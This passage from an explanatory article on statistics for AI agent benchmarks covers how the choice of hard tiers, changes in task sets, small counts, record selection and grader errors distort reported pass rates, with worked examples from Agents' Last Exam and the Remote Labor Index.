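| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% / 63.4% | 20.9% / 34.1% | 0.0% / 5.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% / 54.3% | 12.7% / 29.1% | 0.0% / 10.0% | 13.2% |

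Overall pass rates hide most of the differences between tiers. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24% of the tasks overall, but it passed more than a third on one tier and none on another. The ranking of agents also changes between tiers. Fable 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.7 on Near-Term but earned only half as much partial credit as Opus 4.7 on Last-Exam.

A mold-flow simulation, one of the kinds of work in the Last-Exam tier, shows how an agent can earn partial credit without passing. The agent has to simulate plastic filling a mold and report pressures, forces and times that match a reference to within 1%. On one such task, Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but submitted some estimates instead of the simulator's results, and scored 0.476. The five-hour time limit is not the main obstacle, since only 6.4% of runs on Last-Exam tasks reached it. (Some tasks could also be in the tier because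 they are faulty.)

By late 2026 the hardest tier was no longer at zero. The archived leaderboard for the original version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, shows Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on every tier as of 25 November. This table compares it with the best pass rate that any configuration achieved on each tier in June:

| Tier | Best in June | Opus 5.5, November | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
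|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 53.7% | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| Full-Spectrum | 23.6% | 32.7% | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Last-Exam | 2.6% | 15.8% | 13.2 | 1.9 |

Near-Term rose most in points, but Last-Exam rose about three times as much as Near-Term in log-odds. That ratio depends heavily on luck, because Last-Exam's June record was a single pass. If it had been two passes, Last-Exam's log-odds gain would have been 1.2 instead of 1.9.

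Some of the rise on Last-Exam is surely progress. Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks, and its mean score of 33.9% is well above the June record of 12.8%. But scores on a tier of tasks that agents failed would probably rise somewhat even without progress.

### How selecting failures creates a rise

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It attempts each task once and passes five. The benchmark's makers discard those five and call the other 95 the hard tier. The agent's score on this tier is 0%, because the makers kept only the tasks it failed. If they run the same agent again, it will pass about 5% of the 95 tasks. A chart would show a rise from 0% to about 5% even though the agent has not changed, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

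Requiring more failures makes the tier harder only if the agent is more likely to pass some tasks than others. If every task has the same 5% chance, the makers could keep only tasks that the agent failed three times in a row, and it would still pass about 5% of them on the next run. Suppose instead that the agent has a 50% chance on ten of the 100 tasks and no chance on the other 90. The overall pass rate is again 5%. If the makers keep only the tasks that the agent failed once, about five of the ten passable tasks remain and a rerun gives 2.6%. If they require three failures, about one remains and a rerun gives 0.7%.

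Real agents are probably closer to the second case. In the METR data described earlier, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed. The artificial rise is therefore probably smaller than the 5% figure implies, but it may still matter on a tier where one pass is worth 2.6 points.

The problem is worse when the trend tracks the best score so far. Suppose ten agents, each with an independent 5% chance of passing any task, attempt the 100 tasks once, and the benchmark's makers keep the roughly 60 that all ten failed. On a second run, each agent passes about three of those tasks on average. The luckiest of the ten will pass about six, so the record rises from 0% to about 10% even though no agent has improved.

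It isn't clear how much of this happened on Last-Exam. The tier can't consist only of tasks that every reported run failed, because four of the main configurations in the June results passed one task each. But Sun and colleagues don't say which runs, if any, they used to choose the tasks, or whether the published scores come from those runs.

Fable 5 in Claude Code passed none of the Last-Exam tasks in the paper, but it passed three (7.9%) in a later rerun on the leaderboard that Snorkel AI archived. Its mean score on the tier rose from 5.2% to 16.5%. Choosing failed tasks for Last-Exam may explain part of that rise, but it can't explain why the mean score also rose by almost eight points on each of the other two tiers. Something about the test conditions probably changed too. The estimated cost of the Last-Exam runs went from $840 to $2,091, and Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served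 a different variant of the model from one run to the next.

The simplest way to keep task selection from distorting the trend is to leave out the runs used for that selection. If a benchmark's makers sort tasks into tiers by the results of one set of runs, the first point on the chart should come from a new set of runs.

### Tasks chosen to defeat one agent

Selection can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose agents A and B each pass 50 of 100 tasks, with 35 tasks passed by both. The benchmark's makers then build a hard tier from the 50 tasks that A failed. B passes 15 of them and scores 30%, while A scores 0%. If A came out in March and B in September, scores on the hard tier will rise by 30 points between those months, although the two agents tie on the full set.

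This false lead grows as the two agents' successes overlap less. Two models from the same company may have similar training and fail on similar tasks, so a tier built from tasks that one company's model failed may be harder for that company's next model than for a competitor's.

The harness can create the same effect with a single model. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same tasks in several forms. It passed 48.9% when it received only a screenshot and had to click on coordinates, and 83.1% when it also received a text description of the page's elements and could refer to them by number. Suppose a hard tier consisted of the 51.1% of tasks that it failed with screenshots alone. With the text description, it failed only 16.9% of all tasks, so its score on that tier would rise from 0% to at least two thirds without any change to the model.

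Using many different agents to choose the tasks reduces this bias, because no single agent's weaknesses then determine the tier. Luo and colleagues instead tied difficulty to one model. This suits their purpose of writing training tasks for that model, but a tier built this way would be a poor basis for comparing that model with others.

### How the mix of tasks moves an overall pass rate

An overall pass rate is an average of the tiers' pass rates, each weighted by its share of the tasks. With two tiers that do not overlap:

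overall rate = (share of easy tasks × pass rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × pass rate on hard tasks)

An agent that passes 50% of 60 easy tasks and 5% of 40 hard ones passes 32 of 100 tasks, or 32%. If the benchmark's makers drop 20 typical hard tasks, the same agent passes 31 of 80, or 39%, so its score rises seven points even though it passes no new tasks.

The effect can also hide real progress. Suppose a better agent passes 55% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, but by then the benchmark has 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones. Its overall score is 22%, ten points lower than the weaker agent's, although it is better on both tiers.

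Moving tasks between tiers can raise an agent's score on both tiers without changing its overall score. Suppose ten of the 60 easy tasks are harder than the rest, and the original agent passes only two of them. If the makers move these ten to the hard tier, the agent passes 28 of 50 easy tasks (56%, up from 50%) and four of 50 hard tasks (8%, up from 5%). Its overall pass rate is still 32%.

Sun and colleagues saw the composition effect when they ran Opus 4.7 on their full collection of tasks, which includes about 1,000 private ones. The model passed a higher share of the full collection than of the public set. They attribute this to the public set containing the whole Last-Exam tier, while the private tasks include proportionally more at the Near-Term level. Pass rates by field were still strongly correlated between the two sets (0.89), so the public set is a reasonable guide to which fields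 agents are strong in, but its overall pass rate would understate how much of the full collection they can do.

An agent's overall score depends on the mix of fields as well as the mix of tiers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Replacing a few mathematics tasks with education tasks would probably lower these agents' overall scores.

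### From 152 tasks to 122

The tasks in Agents' Last Exam have already changed once. Snorkel AI puts the original public set at 147 tasks, while Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group that co-leads the benchmark, gives 152 for the set behind the overall scores. The published percentages fit 152. Version 1.1 has 122 tasks, and its leaderboard does not list the ones the makers dropped.

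Version 1.1 almost certainly still includes Last-Exam tasks, even though the 67 Near-Term and 55 Full-Spectrum tasks add up to its total of 122. In the paper's results, the coding tool Cursor, running its own Composer 2.5 model, passed 23 Near-Term tasks, ten Full-Spectrum tasks and no Last-Exam tasks. Those add up to 33, but its overall pass rate corresponds to only 31 distinct tasks. At least two tasks must therefore be in both Near-Term and Full-Spectrum, so the two tiers together have at most 120 distinct tasks. Snorkel AI's sample tasks for version 1.1 also include two that the paper lists under Last-Exam, one on extracting data from a company's annual filing and one on laying out a circuit board.

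Some agents appear on both leaderboards, so we can see how the change affected their scores. This table shows their scores as numbers of tasks, converted from percentages. The last column gives the mean score each agent must have had on the 30 missing tasks if nothing else changed.

| Model and harness | Passes, original version | Passes, v1.1 | Implied mean score on the 30 missing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
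| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 52 of 152 (34.2%) | 52 of 122 (42.6%) | 3% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 43 of 152 (28.3%) | 43 of 122 (35.2%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 of 152 (38.2%) | 53 of 122 (43.4%) | 29% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 36 of 122 (29.5%) | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 46.5 of 152 (30.6%) | 37 of 122 (30.3%) | 75% |

(The half pass for Sol presumably comes from averaging repeated runs.)

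The gains for Astra and Kimi K3 look like a pure composition effect. Each agent passed the same number of tasks as before, but its pass rate rose by seven or eight points because the set became smaller. The 30 tasks that the makers dropped appear to be ones that neither agent could do.

The other rows don't fit that explanation. If the makers had only removed tasks, Sol would have averaged 75% on the same 30 tasks on which Astra averaged 3%. That is hard to believe, since Astra has a higher mean score than Sol on all three original tiers. So at least some v1.1 scores must reflect new runs, different settings or changes to the remaining tasks. MiniMax's reasoning setting went from "high" to "max", and Sol's also seems to have changed. Kimi K3 had the same setting both times, but it produced 7.5 million output tokens on each version even though v1.1 has fewer tasks, which also suggests a new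 run. The makers may also have added tasks, in which case they dropped more than 30.

This makes it risky to join the two versions in one trend. The best score on the original leaderboard is Opus 5.5's 38.2%, and the best on v1.1 is GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5%, a difference of 9.3 points. But Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on v1.1, so 5.2 of those points appear when the same model is scored on v1.1, and only 4.1 separate it from the newer model.

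The change in score from the original version to v1.1 ranges from a gain of 8.4 points for GPT-6 Astra to a loss of 0.3 for Sol, so subtracting 5.2 points from every v1.1 score would not correct the trend. The order of the agents also changes, with Sol ahead of Kimi K3 on the original version and five points behind it on v1.1. Snorkel AI says the makers plan to release a new public subset about every six months, so the problem will recur.

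### Fixing tiers in advance or following the models

Defining difficulty tiers before testing avoids the problem of selecting tasks because agents failed them. ComponentBench bases each task's difficulty label on seven features, including how precisely the agent must click, how crowded the page is and how many similar elements the agent could confuse. One AI model wrote the task specifications and labels, and another turned the specifications into working pages. A person then completed every task twice, confirming that each was possible.

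Guan and colleagues also checked whether the finished pages were as hard as intended, since small changes in spacing or layout can make a task easier or harder than its specification suggests. They replayed the human solution to each task, measured 24 properties of the page, such as target size and the number of overlapping panels, and used fixed thresholds to convert these into the same seven features. The result, which they call "realized difficulty", depends on the page and the human solution, not on which agents passed, so the label does not change when a new model appears.

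The benchmark's shorter version, ComponentBench-Core, does use agents' results to choose its tasks. Its 912 tasks are all hard and concentrate on the kinds of element that agents had not mastered. But Guan and colleagues generated new tasks for it instead of keeping the ones that agents had failed. A model that failed one slider task through bad luck therefore doesn't start with an artificially low score that would later rise, since the new slider tasks were not chosen by its failures. Some bias remains if luck made a whole category look difficult, but with many tasks per category this should be small. It is a good design for a hard tier, although it takes more work than filtering existing tasks.

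The opposite approach is to select tasks of middling difficulty, which ties the selection closely to what models can do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time. In the logistic model, one attempt at a task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of passing, because the curve is steepest there. An attempt gives only 16% less information when the chance is 30% or 70%. A task that nearly every agent fails gives little information about how their abilities differ.

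Ndzomga tested the idea on eight benchmarks and found that it cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while mostly preserving the ranking of agents. Even in the worst case, with harnesses that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The usual measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the harness was new. The method is therefore useful for deciding which of two agents is better, but much less useful for measuring a trend, which depends on the size of the scores.

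A selection of tasks that agents pass 30% to 70% of the time also goes out of date quickly. If agents improve by two units of log-odds, a task they used to pass 30% of the time rises to 76%, one at 50% rises to 88%, and one at 70% rises to 95%, so all three leave the range. The makers can choose new tasks, but the agents used to choose them will again have an average pass rate near 50%, however capable they have become. A chart that joined the scores from successive selections would repeatedly climb and drop, and would show little of the overall improvement. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, when checking for drift, and after major jumps in capability.

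The method is also least usable on the hardest benchmarks. In Ndzomga's data, only four of SciCode's 65 scientific programming problems were in the 30–70% range, too few for a stable result. A benchmark on which the best agent passes 2% of tasks may have no tasks in that range.

### What makers need to publish

Before readers can interpret a tier's trend, the benchmark's makers need to list the tasks in each version of each tier. Sun and colleagues did this for the original Agents' Last Exam, with a chart of every task's mean score for every agent. If the v1.1 leaderboard included the same information, anyone could recalculate scores for both versions on the tasks they share, and the question of the 30 missing tasks would be mostly resolved.

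Benchmark makers also need to state how and when they assigned tasks to tiers. If they used agents' results, they should name the agents and harnesses, give the number of attempts, and mark those runs so that readers can leave them out of the trend. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a first score of 0% on a hard tier is a measurement or a result of how the makers chose the tasks.

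When a benchmark's tasks change, its makers should run several older agents on both versions with the same settings. One agent isn't enough, as the different shifts for Astra and Sol show. The agents should also range from weak to strong, because dropping the hardest tasks affects them differently. For example, if one agent passes 10% of the tasks and another passes 40%, removing a fifth of the tasks, all of which both agents failed, raises their scores to 12.5% and 50%. The gap grows from 30 points to 37.5.

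## How to express a change in a small percentage and test whether it is real

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The early scores depend on only a few passed projects, so the index is a good example for learning to describe a small percentage and to tell a real change from luck.

### The score history

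| Agent | Published | Pass rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By 10 November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 10 November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

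The scores up to July are on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article about the 10 November ranking. The article doesn't name the harnesses. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to Anthropic's published comparisons.

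The last column is the percentage multiplied by 240. Scale Labs says official scores use only the 230 private projects, but the published percentages fit 240. For example, six passes would be 2.6% of 230 projects but 2.5% of 240.

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. Clark (2026) uses the higher figure without comment in *Import AI 464*, an AI research newsletter. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% (35 of 240) if it had failed all of the other 22 projects, and 23.8% (57 of 240) if it had passed them all.

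The current version of the Center for AI Safety's post gives 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240. The simplest explanation is that evaluators later scored the missing 22 projects and Fable 5 passed three of them, but the post doesn't explain the change. The two figures are so close that using either one hardly affects the trend.

### Four descriptions of one rise

This table describes the rise from launch to July, and then from July to November, in four ways.

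| Measure | October 2025 to July 2026 | July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +13.3 | +25.4 |
| Growth factor | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Failures | 97.5% to 84.2%, a cut of 14% | 84.2% to 58.8%, a cut of 30% |
| Log-odds | +2.0 | +1.3 |

A change in percentage points shows a buyer of freelance work how many more projects in every hundred an agent can now do. The 13-point rise is 32 more projects. But near zero, percentage points understate how much the agent has improved, because the pass rate changes little as ability grows. They also count every project equally, whatever it's worth. When the benchmark launched, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but Mazeika and colleagues calculated that these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

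The growth factor shows how much an agent's output has multiplied. It is useful to someone who expects exponential growth, but it depends heavily on the starting count. The factor up to July would be 9.5 if Manus had passed four projects instead of six, and 4.8 if it had passed eight. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled". This is correct from the launch score of 2.5% but not from the previous record of 4.17%, because 38 passes is only 3.8 times ten. If Opus 4.6 had passed one fewer project, the statement would have been correct from the previous record too.

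A growth factor also has a limit. No agent can improve on 41.3% by a factor of more than 2.4.

Failures matter most to someone who wants to know how much work is left for people. They fell little in the first eight months. Human professionals would still have had to do 202 of the 240 projects, down from 234. Near the top of the scale, the failure rate becomes the sensitive measure, since a one-point rise in the score from 98% to 99% halves it. But a few lucky passes can then change it greatly, just as they can change the growth factor near zero.

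Log-odds come closest to measuring ability. Under the logistic model, the rise of 2.0 units up to July is as large an improvement in ability as a rise from 50% to 88%, which is also 2.0 units. This comparison depends on how well the model fits, and it's most accurate if the tasks are about equally hard. Log-odds are also unstable at tiny counts. Going from five to seven passes out of 240 adds 0.34 units, while two extra passes near 50% add only 0.03. At zero passes, log-odds are undefined.

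The four measures can lead to different conclusions about whether progress sped up. The best score rose by about 1.6 points a month from launch to July and by about six points a month from July to November, nearly four times as fast. The monthly gain in log-odds rose from about 0.24 to 0.31, a difference well within the noise. The growth factor did not change, since the score doubled about every three months in both periods.

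### Doubling times

The growth factor can also be expressed as a doubling time, which is the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the factor. The factor of 6.3 up to July is about 2.7 doublings in roughly eight months, or one every three months. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety also described the rise to 41.3% as a doubling every three months, and the counts support this as a description of past growth.

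This doubling time is imprecise because six passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 5.3%, as explained below. Even if the July score were exact, the doubling time up to July would be about two months starting from 1.2%, or about five months starting from 5.3%.

The pattern also can't last, because one more doubling from 41.3% gives 82.5% and the next would exceed 100%. Hinchcliffe makes a similar point when he calls the three-month doubling a retrospective property of a bounded score. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a trend measured in them doesn't have to break in this way, though it may break for other reasons.

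### How much a count can vary by luck

An agent's true pass rate is the share of projects it would pass if there were an endless supply of freelance projects like those in the index. The 240 projects give only an estimate of that rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true pass rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. The usual interpretation is that if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

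The textbook formula for the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate on n tasks. It works badly for small counts. For one pass out of 50 tasks, it gives a range of −1.9% to 5.9%. For zero passes, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent can never pass a task.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids both problems. It includes each possible true rate for which the observed count would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96:

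midpoint = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For six passes out of 240, the midpoint is 3.25% and the half-width is 2.10 points, so the interval runs from about 1.2% to 5.3%. It extends further above the observed 2.5% than below it, since a true rate can't be negative. These are the intervals for the main scores:

| Projects passed | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
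|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | 1.2–5.3% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 2.3–7.5% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 5.5–12.5% |
| 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |
| 99 | 41.3% | 35.2–47.6% |

The official leaderboards don't give intervals. Scale AI's launch leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the top score as "2.50±0.00" directly above a note that the automation rate has no confidence interval. The zeros are presumably placeholders, but a reader could easily mistake them for perfect precision.

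The intervals for 2.5% and 15.8% are far apart, so luck is a very poor explanation for the rise from launch to July. The size of the rise is less certain. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% ranges are about 8 to 19 percentage points for the gain, 1.1 to 2.9 for the change in log-odds, and 2.7 to 15 for the growth factor. The best estimate of the growth factor is about six, but the counts are also compatible with three or 14.

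The same percentage is a much less precise estimate on a smaller benchmark. Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, which is also 15.8%, but the Wilson interval is 7% to 30%.

Zero passes out of 38 also leaves plenty of room. A quick approximation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of tasks, here 7.9%. An agent with a true pass rate of 8% would fail all 38 tasks about 4% of the time, so a 0% score can't rule out an agent that would pass one such task in 13. (The Wilson interval, which splits its 5% error between both ends, gives a slightly higher limit of 9%.)

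### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Dismissing a change whenever the two intervals overlap is too strict a test. The intervals for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 overlap slightly, between 11.8% and 12.5%, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

A better method, McNemar's test, uses the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. It ignores tasks that both agents passed or both failed, since these don't help to separate them. It counts only the tasks the new agent gained (it passed and the old one failed) and the tasks it lost (it failed and the old one passed). If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

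Suppose a new agent gains ten tasks and loses none. If it were no better or worse than the old agent, each changed task would be like a coin flip. Ten flips come out all heads or all tails only about twice in 1,000 attempts, so the agents probably differ. If the new agent gains 20 tasks and loses ten, the net gain is the same, but a split at least that uneven happens by luck about 10% of the time.

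This test requires each agent's result on every task, but headlines give only totals. The totals still limit how strong or weak the evidence for a difference can be. It is strongest if the new agent passed every task the old agent passed, and weakest if the two passed none of the same tasks. The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the agents were equally good. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

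| Change | Passes | No passes in common | Every old pass kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus to Opus 4.6 | 6 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 10 to 20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 20 to 38 | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 38 to 99 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% could easily be luck, and no list of which projects each agent passed would change that. The doubling from 4.17% to 8.33% depends on the overlap. It's probably real, since agents tend to find the same tasks easy, but the totals alone don't prove it. The two later steps stand out from the noise even in the worst case. (A real difference between two scores need not come from the model, and the harness and budget also changed over this period.)

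The worst case gives a rule that needs no statistics software. When two agents attempt the same number of tasks, the difference in passes should exceed twice the square root of their total passes. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the difference is 18 and twice the square root of 58 is about 15, so the rise passes. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the difference is 10 and the threshold is about 11, so the rise falls short. A change that falls short may still be real, but a reader needs the results for each task to check.

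A new agent also needs at least six gains to reach the 0.05 level, because five gains with no losses, or the reverse, would happen by luck one time in 16. A rise from 2% to 6% on 50 tasks (one pass to three) therefore can't reach that level, whichever tasks the two agents passed. On 240 tasks (about five passes to 14), the probability of seeing such a difference by luck is 0.06 if the agents had no passes in common and 0.004 if the new agent kept all five.

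When agents fail almost everything, comparing their failures can be more informative than counting passes. Mazeika and colleagues showed evaluators two agents' work on the same project and asked which was closer to something a client would accept. They converted the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons. This estimate uses comparisons from all the projects, whereas the pass counts differ by only four (six against two).

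The disadvantage is that an agent's Elo score can rise without the agent finishing any more work. The judgements are also noisier. When evaluators chose between the first agent, the second and a tie, they agreed with each other 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

How much an agent's total varies between runs depends on how its chances of passing are spread across projects. An agent that always passes the same six projects and always fails the rest would score exactly 2.5% every time. If it had a 50% chance on each of 12 projects and no chance on the others, it would also average six passes, but nearly 40% of its runs would have four or fewer passes, or eight or more. The Remote Labor Index has three evaluators vote on each piece of work, which reduces grading errors but doesn't measure how the agent's work would differ on another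 attempt.

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 tasks in which an agent must draw a biological conclusion from measurements of single cells. Each agent attempted every task three times. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of its 63 runs, or 25.4%. It passed eight tasks at least once, six at least twice and only two all three times.

A single run of each task could have given a misleading score. If one of the three runs for each task were picked at random, the agent would pass four to seven tasks (19% to 33%) about 92% of the time. The choice of measure affects the score even more. The share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts (an estimate of pass@3) is 38%, while the share with three successes (an estimate of pass^3) is 10%. Comparing one company's pass@3 with another's single-run pass rate would show a large difference even if their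 agents were identical.

Repeating the same tasks measures an agent's score on those tasks more precisely, but it doesn't replace testing the agent on more tasks. Diks and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 16.3% to 37.3% for 16 passes in 63 runs, which treats the runs as independent. They left the intervals off their charts because the runs share a set of tasks. Three runs of one task tend to agree, so they provide less information than one run on each of three different tasks.

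Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For Opus 4.8, the published counts imply a ρ of about 0.5, so its 63 runs are as informative as about 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 13–43%.

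Even this is probably too narrow, because the 21 tasks come from only five biological studies, with three to five tasks each. A single mistake about a study may cause an agent to fail several of that study's tasks.

The Remote Labor Index could have a similar problem. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, and most of the early passes were in a few areas, including audio editing, image generation and report writing. A model that gets better at making logos may start to pass several projects at once. If results within a category had a correlation of 0.1, which is only an assumption, the 240 projects would be equivalent to about 124 independent ones. The interval for 15.8% would then widen from 12–21% to about 10–23%. With the same correlation among gains and losses, the increase from 20 to 38 passes would be convincing only if the two agents had about eight or more passes in common.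 The rise from six to 38, and the later rise to 99, would still be far larger than expected from chance.

### Why record scores are biased upwards

All these tests assume that the researcher chose the two agents before seeing their scores. A record series breaks this assumption because its agents are chosen for having the highest scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one.

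The launch results show how large this effect can be. The six agents in the main results passed six, five, five, four, three and two projects, an average of 4.2. If all six had had the same true pass rate, luck alone would have given the best of them about seven passes on average, one more than the six Manus got. The 2.5% record is therefore weak evidence that Manus was better than the others. The Elo scores are better evidence that the agents really differed.

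Reporting only the best of several setups for one agent adds to the bias. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two harnesses and put the better result, four passes instead of two, in their main table. That harness may well have been better, but picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the reported score on average even if the harnesses are equally good.

The record, meaning the best score so far, tends to rise as more agents are entered, even if the agents aren't improving. Suppose that companies submit 20 agents to a benchmark of 240 tasks, and that each agent has a 5% chance of passing each task. An agent passes 12 tasks on average. After five entries, the record will average about 16 passes (6.7%), and after 20 entries almost 19 (7.8%). A chart of the record would show growth by a factor of more than 1.5, although the twentieth agent is no better than the first.

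The record series also leaves out new models that score poorly, so it shows what the best agent can do but not how a typical new model performs. The Decoder noted that Gemini 3 Pro, which was newer than most of the agents around it, scored 1.25%, near the bottom of the leaderboard.

Following one product line reduces the bias, because each new version enters the series whether or not it sets a record. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.5 passed 9, 10, 20 and 51 projects, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 passed 38, 43 and 99. Luck could easily explain the Opus step from 9 to 10 and the Fable step from 38 to 43, but not the last step in either line. The 41.3% record is much too high to be a lucky result among similar agents, since Fable 5.2 passed 48 more projects than the runner-up.

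The most direct check is to rerun the record-holder and plot the new score. If its record was partly due to luck, the second score will tend to be lower.

### A procedure for reading a headline

Suppose a headline announces that Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 15.8% for Fable 5.

1. Convert the percentages into passes. Here they are 43 and 38 out of 240. If a percentage doesn't match a whole number of passes, look for missing tasks or averaged runs.
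2. Check that both scores use the same tasks, pass rule, harness, budget and number of attempts. If they don't, the change may not come from the model.
3. Compare the difference in passes with twice the square root of their sum. The difference is five and the threshold is 18, so the totals don't show that Fable 5.1 is better.
4. If the difference falls short, look for results on each task, and count the gains and losses. Even if Fable 5.1 kept every earlier pass, it would have five gains and no losses, one short of the minimum of six.
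5. If the tasks come in related groups, or the score pools several runs of each task, demand a larger difference.
6. If the score is a record, find out how many agents and setups competed for it, and look for a second run.
7. If the change survives, quote it in points together with the two counts. Use log-odds to compare it with a change elsewhere on the scale. As a rough guide, quote a growth factor or doubling time only if the starting count is at least 20.

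## Faulty tasks, weak graders and what a pass is worth

The statistical tests for luck assume that the grader marks every result correctly, but graders accept some wrong results (false passes) and reject some right ones (false fails). Even when both errors are rare, false passes can make up nearly half of a score near zero, and false fails can keep an almost perfect agent's score well below 100%.

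### How grading errors change a score

Let t be the true rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work really meets the standard. ("True" here refers to correct grading, not to the absence of luck.) The score is then:

measured rate = t × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − t) × false-pass rate

The first term counts the right results that the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong results it accepts. The false-fail rate is the share of right results that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts.

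If a grader rejects 10% of correct results and accepts 1.5% of wrong ones, an agent that truly succeeds on 2% of tasks will score about 3.3%, with 1.8 points from real successes and about 1.5 from false passes. Nearly half of its passes are false. An agent that truly succeeds on 95% of tasks will score about 86%.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of failures that are false |
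|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 6.8% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 45.8% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 0% | 100% |

With these error rates, the score is too high when the true rate is below 13% and too low when it is above. The makers of a hard benchmark should therefore recheck the passes first, which also takes little work because there are few. When scores are near the ceiling, they should recheck the failures.

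Anyone who knows both error rates can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true pass rate from the score. Epidemiologists do this to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When the score is near zero, the estimate depends heavily on the false-pass rate. A score of 3.3% implies a true rate of 2.6% if the grader accepts 1% of wrong results, but only 0.3% if it accepts 3%.

If both error rates stay constant, the measured rate is a linear function of the true rate. In the example, each percentage point added to the true rate adds 0.885 points to the score, so a trend in percentage points is shifted and slightly flattened but keeps its shape. Growth factors are distorted more. When the true rate triples from 2% to 6%, the score only about doubles, from 3.3% to 6.8%. If an agent's true rate doubled from 2% to 4% and again to 8%, its scores would be 3.3%, 5.0% and 8.6%, so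 a constant growth factor would appear to rise.

Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false pass. If each wrong attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of passing, an agent that can't do a task has a 14% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts. A pass@10 score on a hard benchmark may therefore come mostly from grading errors.

### Tasks that no agent passes

Some false fails happen on every run because the task is faulty. If a task rejects every correct result, its scores look the same as those of a very hard task.

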